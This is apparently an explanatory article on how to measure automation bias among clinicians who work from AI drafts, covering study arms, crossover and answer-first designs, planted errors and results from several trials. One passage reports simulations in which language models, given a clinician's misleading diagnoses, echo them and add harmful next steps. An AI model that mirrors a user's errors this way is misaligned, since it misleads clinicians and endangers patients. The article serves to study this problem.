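# Measuring automation bias in clinicians who work from AI drafts, by expert-graded harm and preference

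## Automation bias and what a study of AI drafts measures

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other available evidence should have led to a different conclusion. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying pilots. It has since become a common concern in medicine, where software now proposes diagnoses, marks suspicious areas on scans and drafts notes and treatment advice. An AI draft is any such text or advice that a clinician can accept, edit or reject before it counts as their own answer.

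The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output, so that "the clinician becomes the final filter". This protects patients only if people review well, and AHRQ doubts that they do so consistently. People rely on automation most when they are rushed or overloaded, and hospitals often adopt AI tools to relieve overloaded staff. So it matters how often, and by how much, deferring to a given tool makes a given group of clinicians' answers worse.

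### Deferring too much and too little

The opposite failure is under-reliance, in which a clinician rejects or ignores correct AI advice that would have improved the answer. Five radiology societies call this algorithmic aversion in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. Earlier researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, called over-reliance "misuse" of automation and under-reliance "disuse". A study should look for both failures, since reducing one may increase the other. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) point out that a strongly negative attitude to AI can lead professionals to disregard all its suggestions, including the good ones.

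Researchers define over-deference in different ways, which affects what they count. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues define over-reliance as agreeing with an AI suggestion after little or no reflection. Their definition includes a radiologist who accepts a correct suggestion with little thought, even though no patient is worse off, but excludes one who thinks hard about a wrong suggestion and is persuaded by it. Other researchers look only at the answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with residents (doctors in specialist training) reading breast images, counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion instead of the correct answer. That rule is easy to apply, but it probably overcounts, because some residents would have made the same mistake without the AI.

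Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object to the word "complacency", which implies that the user is at fault. They describe several routes to error that don't involve laziness. A tool that raises many false alarms takes up time and attention, so the user searches the raw data less thoroughly. A radiologist who would ordinarily call a woman back over a faintly suspicious spot may instead wait to see whether the computer marks it, and let the case go when it does not. They also found that automation-bias effects could coexist with users' reported mistrust of the tool, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

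### From cockpits to clinics

Alberdi and colleagues trace the phrase "automation bias" to work by Kathleen Mosier and others on pilots in a simulated flight. The phrase was in print by 1996, in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues.

Linda Skitka, a psychologist in the same research programme, ran an experiment that shows the basic method. She describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates tracked a moving target on a screen while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments never did. Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six that needed a response and a wrong instruction for six others.

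Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though correct instruments were in plain view, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Overestimating the aid's accuracy does not explain why they followed it, because on average they guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

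Studies in medicine have found effects similar to those seen in undergraduates at a simulator. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces automation bias from aviation to clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians warnings or suggestions about a patient. In one experiment in the review, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking hints at the mechanism, since the readers looked at the unflagged cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Sánchez treats the result as a signal, which seems right given that the experiment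 had only ten readers and a test set with many AI errors.

Some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice, whatever its source. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

### Two meanings of "commission" and "omission"

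Skitka divides errors induced by automation into two kinds. An error of commission happens when a person follows a wrong instruction or warning without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. An error of omission happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. Imperfect aids produce both, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature.

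Experts who grade medical answers for harm use "commission" and "omission" differently from human-factors researchers. For graders, an error of commission is recommending something that should not be done, and an error of omission is leaving out something that should be done. These terms describe what is wrong with the answer, whereas the human-factors terms describe how the machine's failure led to the error. The same error can therefore be one of commission in one sense and omission in the other.

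Suppose an AI draft advises rest at home for a patient with a sudden, very severe headache, and the clinician agrees and orders no scan. In human-factors terms this is an error of commission because the clinician followed wrong advice, even though the harm comes from not ordering the scan. Now suppose a draft lists a patient's medicines without warning of a dangerous interaction, and the clinician, who would normally have checked, prescribes the interacting drug. This is an error of omission in the human-factors sense, although the harm comes from prescribing the drug.

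Reports on mammography use the terms in a third way. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) uses "commission" for false positives (a normal mammogram read as malignant) and "omission" for false negatives (a cancer read as normal). The simplest solution is to keep "commission" and "omission" for the human-factors sense and to call the two sources of harm in an answer *wrong action* and *missing action*.

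### How a typical study runs

Researchers collect or write a set of patient cases for which experts can say what a good answer contains. They then recruit clinicians and divide them, usually at random, into groups called arms. In the unaided arm, clinicians answer with their usual resources but no AI. In the assisted arm, they can also see an AI draft or consult an AI system. Experts who did not help write the answers then grade them without knowing which arm each came from. Without this blinding, a grader's strong views about AI could affect the ratings. The researchers then compare the arms.

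In a trial that Sánchez summarises, Goh and colleagues gave six complex written cases to fifty attending (fully qualified) and resident physicians in internal, family and emergency medicine. The physicians used either conventional resources alone or those plus the language model GPT-4. Blinded experts scored their diagnostic reasoning against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians seem to have under-relied on the model, leaving much of its good advice unused, but the researchers did not test that explanation against others, such as poor prompting.

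Graders can produce three kinds of outcome:

- The quality score is a rating or rubric total for each answer, which researchers usually report as an average for each arm.
- Preference is a grader's choice of the better of two answers to the same case, with or without the option of a tie.
- The harm rate is the share of answers that graders judge could injure the patient, at or above a stated severity.

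Rubric scores, preferences and harm grades can conflict for the same answer. A thorough, well-organised treatment plan with one tenfold dosing error may earn most of the rubric points, and graders may even prefer it to a terse alternative, but the error could kill the patient.

### The mammography experiment

The best-known demonstration of automation bias in clinicians used a simpler outcome than any of these. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. The category guides what happens to the patient next. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a category they believed came from an AI system.

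The AI's suggestion was correct in all of the first ten cases, which gave the readers reason to trust it, and wrong in 12 of the remaining 40. The readers fell into three groups by experience. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives each group's size and average time reading mammograms.

| Group | Readers | Average mammography experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
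|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were good. Bad suggestions made all three do far worse, though experience reduced the drop. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale. Diagnostic Imaging reports that they rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two. In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch said he had expected the effect in novices but was surprised to see it in experienced readers.

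The suggestions did not come from an AI, however. The researchers chose them and presented them as a system's output, which let them control exactly which ones were wrong. The experiment therefore measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. It does not measure how often a real product would mislead them. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no effect on any patient. The high error rate could distort the result in either direction. Readers may grow suspicious if they see frequent mistakes, and may stop checking if a tool hardly ever fails.

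As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers also did not compare these results with reading without AI. The figures of about 80% are the radiologists' scores on cases where the suggestion was right, so part of the gap may come from the help of correct suggestions, and part from differences in difficulty between the two sets of cases. Deference is by far the most likely explanation for most of the gap, because a drop of 60 points is hard to attribute to difficulty alone and the readers' errors leaned towards the suggested category. But the size of the harm relative to unaided reading remains unknown.

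*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did include that comparison, in a smaller experiment. Nine readers rated 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. When the AI flagged an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times. This suggests less automation bias among very experienced readers than Dratsch and colleagues found, but 30 readings per group are too few to settle the matter. We also can't learn much from either experiment about generalists working from written advice.

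Deference is also harder to detect in written drafts. If a radiologist copies the AI's wrong BI-RADS category, the error is easy to trace because the two numbers match. But a physician can keep half of a draft, reword a quarter and add a paragraph, and only an expert who reads the final answer can tell whether it still contains the error.

### What a comparison of averages leaves out

An AI draft helps on some cases and misleads on others, and a clinician's average score combines both effects, so the benefit can hide the harm. This happened in Skitka's flight simulation. Students with an automated aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. On the 88 events where the aid gave correct guidance, the averages were 83.03 and 71.85. By subtraction, on the 12 events where the aid failed, students with it responded correctly to fewer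 than 6, and those without it to nearly 12. However, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) wrote in *Does automation bias decision-making?* that participants without the aid out-performed those with it, in what seems to be the same experiment. Their statement is consistent with these figures if it refers to the events on which the aid failed.

A similar pattern appeared with computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Earlier studies had concluded that on average it either helped or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased some readers' errors on other cases.

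Skitka could break down her total because she knew whether the aid had been right on each event. A trial that reports only one average for each arm can't be broken down this way. The two-point difference between Goh and colleagues' arms could have arisen if the physicians ignored GPT-4 almost entirely, or if it helped them on several cases and misled them on nearly as many. The difference between the averages is the net effect of help and deference to wrong answers. To separate the two, researchers need to know which drafts were wrong, so some plant the errors themselves.

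## Choosing the arms and the order in which clinicians see the draft

Knowing which drafts are wrong helps only if researchers have something to compare the clinicians' answers with. They can compare assisted clinicians with unaided ones or with the AI alone, over all the cases or only some. These choices determine whether a study can detect over-deference.

### What each comparison shows

Comparing the assisted and unaided arms across all cases gives the net effect of the AI. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool needs this figure, but the net effect can hide over-deference, as it did in Skitka's flight simulation.

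Comparing the assisted arm with the AI alone shows what the clinician adds or removes. If assisted clinicians score below the AI, they have rejected good advice or made mistakes of their own. If they score above it, they have caught errors or contributed something the AI lacked. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Their 70 US physicians (39 residents and 31 attendings, nearly all in internal medicine) diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Unaided answers averaged 75%. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering averaged 85%, those who answered first and then revised averaged 82%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. The differences between the AI and the assisted physicians could easily be due to chance, but such similar scores could come from physicians who copied everything or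 from physicians who corrected some of the AI's errors and spoiled some of its good answers.

The score for the AI alone also depends on how researchers turn its output into an answer. Everett and colleagues' system listed seven next steps in no particular order, while the physicians could give only three, so the researchers scored the first three on the list. Another rule might have given another score. (The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be a median set beside the physicians' means.)

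To isolate over-deference, researchers should compare the two arms only on cases where the draft was harmful, meaning that a patient could be injured if the clinician followed it. The unaided arm shows how often clinicians would have given a harmful answer to those cases anyway. Any excess in the assisted arm is harm that the draft added. Here is an invented example with 100 cases, each answered once in each arm:

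| Cases | Harmful answers, unaided arm | Harmful answers, assisted arm |
|---|---|---|
| 80 with a sound draft | 8 (10%) | 4 (5%) |
| 20 with a harmful draft | 4 (20%) | 8 (40%) |
| All 100 | 12 (12%) | 12 (12%) |

The overall harm rate was the same in both arms, but seeing the draft doubled the rate on the harmful-draft cases, from 20% to 40%, and halved it on the other cases.

An unaided arm is needed to separate the effect of a harmful draft from the difficulty of the case. AI systems often fail on cases that are hard for people too, so comparing assisted clinicians' results on harmful drafts with their results on sound ones can overstate the draft's effect. In the example, that comparison gives a gap of 35 percentage points (40% against 5%), but the draft added only 20, because the unaided clinicians also did worse on the harmful-draft cases. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and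 colleagues has this weakness because it had no unaided arm.

Even the comparison with unaided clinicians measures slightly more than deference. A clinician may reject a bad draft and still do worse because reading it used up time. To find out whether the error passed from the draft into the answer, researchers have to read both.

### Why every clinician needs the same draft

To sort cases by whether the draft is harmful, researchers need one fixed draft per case, which they write or generate before the study and show unchanged to every assisted clinician. Graders rate the drafts separately, ideally on the same harm scale as the answers and before any clinician has responded. Because each case has only one draft, researchers can pick out the cases with harmful drafts in the unaided arm too, where nobody saw the draft.

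When clinicians chat freely with the AI, there is no single draft to grade. They ask different questions and get different advice, and even identical questions may get different answers. Everett and colleagues found that their system could suggest different diagnoses to participants who had entered the same case.

Researchers could grade each conversation instead, but the unaided clinicians have no conversations to compare them with. Selecting the conversations that went wrong could also select clinicians who were more likely to be wrong anyway. A clinician who suggests a mistaken theory to a chatbot may get worse advice than one who describes the case neutrally, and might well have given a wrong answer without the chatbot. Comparing that clinician with the average unaided clinician would blame the AI for an error that was partly the clinician's own.

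Fixed drafts suit tools that show clinicians text automatically, such as software that drafts replies to patients' messages. For chatbots, they still allow a clean measurement, but the situation is somewhat artificial, because clinicians who can question a chatbot may expose a mistake that they would miss in a fixed draft.

### The NOHARM study

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026) built a safety test for medical AI from electronic consultations, in which a physician writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. In April 2026 they ran a randomised, chat-based study on the same cases with 101 US generalists, all board-certified attending physicians: 46 in internal medicine, 32 in family medicine, 21 in emergency medicine and two in general practice.

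Each physician wrote management plans for six cases, two in each of three arms, for a total of 606 plans. In the conventional arm, they could search the internet and consult reference works but not use AI tools. In the assisted arm, they could also chat with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In the third arm, they could use any resource, including commercial clinical AI products. Software graded each plan against a list of actions that specialists had rated for that case. Appropriate actions raised the composite score, while wrong or missing ones lowered it, and more severe errors lowered it more.

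The main analysis was by intention to treat, so the researchers counted every answer in its assigned arm, whether or not the physician used the AI. Physicians scored higher in both arms that allowed AI than in the conventional arm. Because this analysis keeps the randomised groups intact, it is good evidence that offering AI raised the scores. It is weaker evidence about the effect of using AI, since only 72 of the 101 physicians sent the supplied chatbot any messages.

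Wu and colleagues therefore added an as-treated analysis, which grouped the answers by whether the physician had used AI, and found a larger gap. They call this analysis exploratory and non-causal because physicians who choose to consult an AI may differ in skill from those who don't, and the cases they consult it on may differ from the others.

Low use makes automation bias especially hard to measure. Physicians who never open the chat window cannot defer to its contents, so an intention-to-treat analysis could find little added harm only because many of them ignored the tool. Showing the draft on the screen beside the case largely avoids this problem, though researchers should still check that clinicians read it.

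The assisted physicians improved, but they left out many of the chatbot's appropriate recommendations and still scored below many AI systems working alone. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added all the chatbot's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and the chatbot as they had used it. This looks like under-reliance, but the size of the shortfall is less certain because the grading software often marked an action as missing when a plan only implied it. Many of the missing actions in the benchmark also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a generalist may not think of as part of a written plan.

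We can learn much less from the study about over-deference. Wu and colleagues compared the chats with the finished plans and counted the appropriate recommendations that the AI made and the physician left out, as well as those that the physician included and the AI had not made. They do not report how often physicians copied inappropriate ones. They also present the result as harm reduction, but they compare the arms on the composite score. They give the share of cases with potentially severe harm for each AI system, which ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, but not for each arm of physicians. The composite could rise because physicians wrote fuller plans, even if just as many plans contained a dangerous error.

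An earlier trial shows why the missing figures matter. It randomised 92 attending and resident physicians in internal, family and emergency medicine to work with or without GPT-4. *Better Together* (2025), a news release from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, reports that the physicians with GPT-4 scored significantly higher. Graders saw potential for mild-to-moderate harm in 3.7% of responses from the GPT-4 arm and 5.3% from the unaided arm. The potential for severe harm was nearly identical in the two arms.

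### Parallel groups, crossovers and second looks

That trial used parallel groups, so each physician worked in only one arm. This design prevents anything the assisted physicians learn from the AI from affecting the unaided answers. But clinicians vary a great deal in skill, so researchers need many of them to distinguish the difference between arms from the differences between people.

In a crossover study, such as Wu and colleagues', each clinician works in every arm and so acts as their own comparison. This needs fewer clinicians, but it introduces problems of learning and carry-over. Learning means that clinicians get better at the task as they go, or remember a case they have seen before. Carry-over means that one arm affects how they behave in the next. For example, a physician who has just read a very thorough AI plan may write a more thorough one unaided than they otherwise would.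 If a physician has just caught a dangerous error in a draft, they may distrust later drafts, and then the study will find less automation bias than there would be in ordinary work.

Wu and colleagues dealt with both problems by counterbalancing (giving different physicians the arms in different orders) and by adjusting for each case's position in the sequence. They also gave each physician six different cases, so nobody could remember an earlier answer. Counterbalancing works well against learning, since practice then benefits every arm about equally, but less well against carry-over, which may run mostly in one direction. If using AI changes later unaided work but not the reverse, the unaided scores shift even when the orders are balanced. A simple check is to compare the arms using only each clinician's first block of cases, before anything could carry over.

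Unless a study counterbalances the order of its arms, the effect of practice is hard to separate from the effect of AI assistance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), 116 clinicians diagnosed images of skin lesions in three phases: first without AI, then with the AI's diagnoses, and finally with the diagnoses and explanations. In a simple comparison of the phases, any improvement from practice would look like an effect of the AI.

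In an answer-then-revise study, each clinician commits to an answer, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. This is the most direct way to observe a harmful reversal, in which a clinician changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. Half of Everett and colleagues' trial, the second-opinion arm, used this design. Physicians answered with their usual resources, pasted the case and their answers into the AI system, and revised after reading its response. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%).

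People change their answers when they take a second look, with or without AI. A physician rereading a case may notice a missed laboratory value or abandon a correct diagnosis. Everett and colleagues had no group that revised without AI. They used the second-opinion arm's own first answers as the unaided baseline, so an unknown share of the gains and losses may come from reconsidering. Some may also come from grading noise, since 11 of the 12 losses were a single point.

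Physicians in their first-opinion arm had the AI's help from the start and still outscored the unaided baseline by about ten points, so second looks can't explain all of the gains. There is no similar evidence about the losses, which matter more for measuring over-deference.

To separate the draft's effect from the effect of reconsidering, a study needs a control group that answers, reconsiders for the same amount of time without AI, and answers again. Suppose 8% of answers get worse after clinicians see the draft, and 3% get worse in the control group. The draft then accounts for about five of those eight percentage points. Researchers should make the same subtraction for answers that improve, or they will overstate how much the draft helps.

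Another kind of control tests whether clinicians treat AI differently from other evidence. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish primary care physicians to make decisions about written cases of possible urinary tract infection, before and after seeing a diagnostic signal. They randomly presented the signal as either an AI prediction or the result of a dipstick test, a common urine test, with the same stated accuracy. Both groups reconsidered their decisions with new evidence, so a difference between them would reflect the source of the signal. This helps separate automation bias from the ordinary deference to advice described in the previous section, but it does not replace a control group that reconsiders without new evidence.

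### Whether the draft comes first or second

Asking clinicians for an answer before they see the draft may itself reduce over-deference, because they can then check the draft against their own view. In practice, clinicians often see the draft first, so a study that always asks for their answer first could underestimate how much they over-defer in practice.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared showing physicians an AI's prediction before and after they made their own diagnosis. The 153 participants were primary care physicians with an average of six years in practice. Each looked at photographs of 12 skin conditions and named up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI's prediction was wrong in about two or three of the 12 cases. Some physicians answered first, then saw the prediction and revised their answers. Others saw the prediction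 from the start, then reconsidered their answers with it hidden, so that both groups would make the same effort. The researchers also varied how the prediction was explained, from only a confidence figure to a rationale written by a language model.

The study classed participants as deferential if they got every case wrong that the AI got wrong. Showing the AI's prediction first generally raised the share of deferential physicians. The largest increase, 19 percentage points, came with the written rationales. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes clinicians who saw the advice first as "noticeably more likely to defer to it". *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's account of the study for MIT, suggests that systems should ask users for their own diagnosis before offering one.

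The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The eight combinations of order and explanation averaged about 19 physicians each, so a difference of 19 percentage points amounts to roughly four people. The main text of the December 2025 preprint gives no significance test for that difference. A smaller difference in the same direction among 623 laypeople was not statistically significant. The order also had no detectable effect on the physicians' final accuracy.

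Many physicians could also be labeled "deferential" just because the cases were hard. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, about 70 to 80% of them would misdiagnose all of the two or three cases the AI got wrong, even if they ignored the AI.

The same low baseline weakens the evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that physicians are resilient to the AI's mistakes. They report that wrong AI predictions had minimal effect on the physicians' final decisions, but physicians who would have been wrong anyway had very little accuracy to lose. To detect over-deference, researchers need cases that unaided clinicians usually get right, and they should run a pilot to find them. Cases that suit one group may not suit another. Xu and colleagues also tested 320 medical students on the same task and found a higher proportion of deferential participants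 than among the physicians.

Everett and colleagues' trial seems to offer only weak evidence pointing the other way. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second, but the gap on the overall score was only three points. That gap could be chance, and the trial was designed to detect a gap of ten.

Both results could be true. If seeing the draft first makes clinicians follow it more closely, they will do better when it is good and worse when it is bad. The AI in Everett and colleagues' trial scored 87% by itself, so following it usually helped. A study with worse drafts could find the opposite, even if clinicians behaved the same way. Average scores therefore can't show which order is safer. Researchers should instead use the harmful-draft cases to compare how much each order changes the harm rate from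 its own baseline. The baseline for seeing the draft first is unaided clinicians, and the baseline for seeing it second is a group that revises without AI.

### When the AI sees the clinician's answer

The two arms in Everett and colleagues' trial differed in the advice physicians saw as well as when they saw it, which complicates the comparison. Physicians in the second-opinion arm pasted their own answers into the system before it gave its advice. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the second-opinion cases and 3% of the first-opinion cases.

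In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in simulations with 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight language models. Each model analysed a case by itself, then again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps. The second time, it was told to do its own analysis and not to mimic the clinician. With expert input, the share of runs in which the model listed at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

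The researchers then tried misleading input. They removed the correct diagnosis from the clinician's list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest, most of which could harm the patient. On average, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone, and GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points. The average share of harmful steps in GPT-4o's recommendations was 34.2 points higher than without the clinician's input, while Gemini 3 Pro's share rose by about half a point at most. Because models differ this much, researchers need to test the particular system they plan to use.

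No clinicians made decisions in these simulations, so the simulations don't show how many would have accepted the errors the AI returned. But they do show a flaw in answer-then-revise studies that use a live AI. If a physician enters a wrong answer and the AI repeats it in what looks like an independent opinion, the physician may become more confident and keep it. The study then records no change, and therefore no harmful reversal, even though the AI reinforced an error it might otherwise have corrected.

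A fixed draft solves this problem too. Researchers can generate it from the case alone and show the same text to one group before they answer and to another group afterwards, so that only the timing differs. To study live conversation, they can also run the AI on each case without the clinician's input and compare the results to estimate how far the clinician changed the advice. They should record the exact wording of the prompts. When Lopez and colleagues added a sentence admitting that the clinician was unsure, the three models they tested repeated far fewer of the mildly and moderately harmful steps, though the effect on the most dangerous ones was less consistent.

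## Planting errors in the drafts

A fixed draft also lets researchers control which cases contain an error. This matters because a good AI system may not make enough serious mistakes to study if its drafts are used unaltered. In the NOHARM benchmark, the lowest rate for any system was 2.9% of cases with advice that had potential for severe harm. At that rate, a study with 50 cases would have one or two dangerous drafts, and its result would depend on the details of those cases. Recruiting more clinicians wouldn't solve this, because they would all read the same drafts.

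Some kinds of error are rarer still. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test in which GPT-4 drafted replies to messages from patients aged 12 to 17 or from adults writing on their behalf. GPT-4 disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for in less than 1% of cases. At that rate, researchers would have to generate more than 1,000 drafts to get ten with this error.

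One way to avoid this problem is to select cases that the AI got wrong. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, 22 physicians at a Japanese university hospital (five interns, eight residents and nine attendings) diagnosed 16 written cases, half with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses and half without it. The list included the correct diagnosis in eight cases and left it out in the other eight. Using real errors is an advantage, but researchers can't decide how serious those errors are, and the cases that an AI gets wrong may be unusually hard.

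A planted error is a mistake that researchers put into a draft on purpose. They can then give one group of clinicians a sound draft and another group a faulty draft of the same case. The case is equally difficult for both groups, so a difference between their answers should come from the error.

### An early experiment with biased predictions

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) planted errors in a survey that began before the release of ChatGPT. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be the cause. Two cases had no AI predictions and served as a baseline. Six included predictions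 from an AI model, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased.

The bias followed a simple rule that differed between groups of participants. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the study's registration, lists three versions: the model always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, or COPD when the X-ray had been through a particular image filter. The rules imitate a known fault of AI models, which can learn misleading shortcuts from their training data. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith quote one of the researchers, who says that if doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model trained on their records could learn that women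 are at lower risk.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time at baseline. The standard model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Half the participants also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. With the heatmaps, the biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 points instead of 11.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians did not recover their accuracy even though some heatmaps, according to Malcom and Smith, pointed to plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

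The baseline let Jabbour and colleagues show that clinicians did worse with biased predictions than with no AI. The overall average, however, depends heavily on the proportion of errors that researchers plant. Half of the predictions came from the biased model, and the average effect of AI was a loss of about four points. If one prediction in ten had been biased and clinicians had responded in the same way, the average would have been a gain of about 1.5 points. At roughly one in five, it would have been zero. Because researchers choose this proportion, they should report the results for faulty and sound drafts separately.

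### How to plant an error

Researchers should first choose errors that could injure a patient. Missing a misspelled street name in a referral letter, for example, does little harm. The best source is the AI tool's own mistakes. Researchers can run the tool on many cases, ask experts to find the dangerous errors, and plant similar ones in the study's drafts. They should include both wrong actions and missing actions, because clinicians may find omissions harder to notice.

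Each error should be plausible, but clinicians must also be able to detect it from the case. For example, a draft might recommend ibuprofen for an attack of gout, which is reasonable for many patients but dangerous for someone with advanced kidney disease. If the case includes a blood test that shows the disease, a careful reader can tell that the advice is wrong. Without the blood test, accepting the draft would not be automation bias, because nothing in the case contradicts it.

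The error should also match the rest of the draft in style. Sánchez raises the concern that fluent, confident text from language models may make automation bias more likely, though the studies in that review did not test this directly. A clumsy insertion would lose whatever effect the fluency has. It may also leave contradictions that give the error away, such as recommending ibuprofen in one paragraph and warning against it in the next. The sound and faulty versions should be identical except for the error and anything that depends on it.

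Experts then need to confirm that the planted error is actually wrong. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports such a check in a test of an AI system that recommended insulin doses and listed the patient features behind each recommendation. For ten cases, the researchers made faulty explanations by shuffling which features went with which contributions. Experts checked that none of the results described a plausible but rare clinical situation. The researchers did not tell the clinicians that the explanations were faulty.

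The sound drafts need the same scrutiny, since an AI system may have made mistakes in them. An unnoticed mistake would lower the comparison group's scores and make the planted errors look less harmful than they were.

Experts should also judge whether clinicians in the target group would usually avoid the mistake unaided. Experts can misjudge what others know, so the researchers should check these judgments in the pilot they use to select cases.

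Next, the researchers decide how many errors each clinician will see and in what order. A good approach is to give half the clinicians a faulty draft for case A and a sound one for case B, and do the reverse for the other half. Every clinician then sees the same number of errors, and every case has a sound version for comparison. Starting with several sound drafts also helps clinicians settle into using the tool as they would at work.

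Finally, the researchers debrief the participants, who may have believed that every draft came straight from the AI. They should first ask whether anyone suspected that the errors were deliberate, because suspicion could have changed how carefully people read. They should then go through each planted error and give the correct advice, without waiting for the whole study to end, since a physician who accepted a wrong dose could prescribe it in the meantime. Participants debriefed early might warn colleagues who have yet to take part, so researchers should ask them to keep the details to themselves.

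### The trial in Pakistan

A team led from Lahore University of Management Sciences, including Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and Ayesha Ali, planted errors in advice from a language model. They ran the trial from 20 June to 15 August 2025 and reported it in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial accepted physicians with full or provisional registration and did not require a particular specialty.

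In ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and choose whether to look at recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received unmodified recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The study describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and says that trained doctors should be able to identify them.

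Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. The grading scheme, set out in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, the physician's top diagnosis, and up to three next steps. The score therefore reflects the quality of the answers and doesn't measure how many could have injured a patient.

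| Outcome | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

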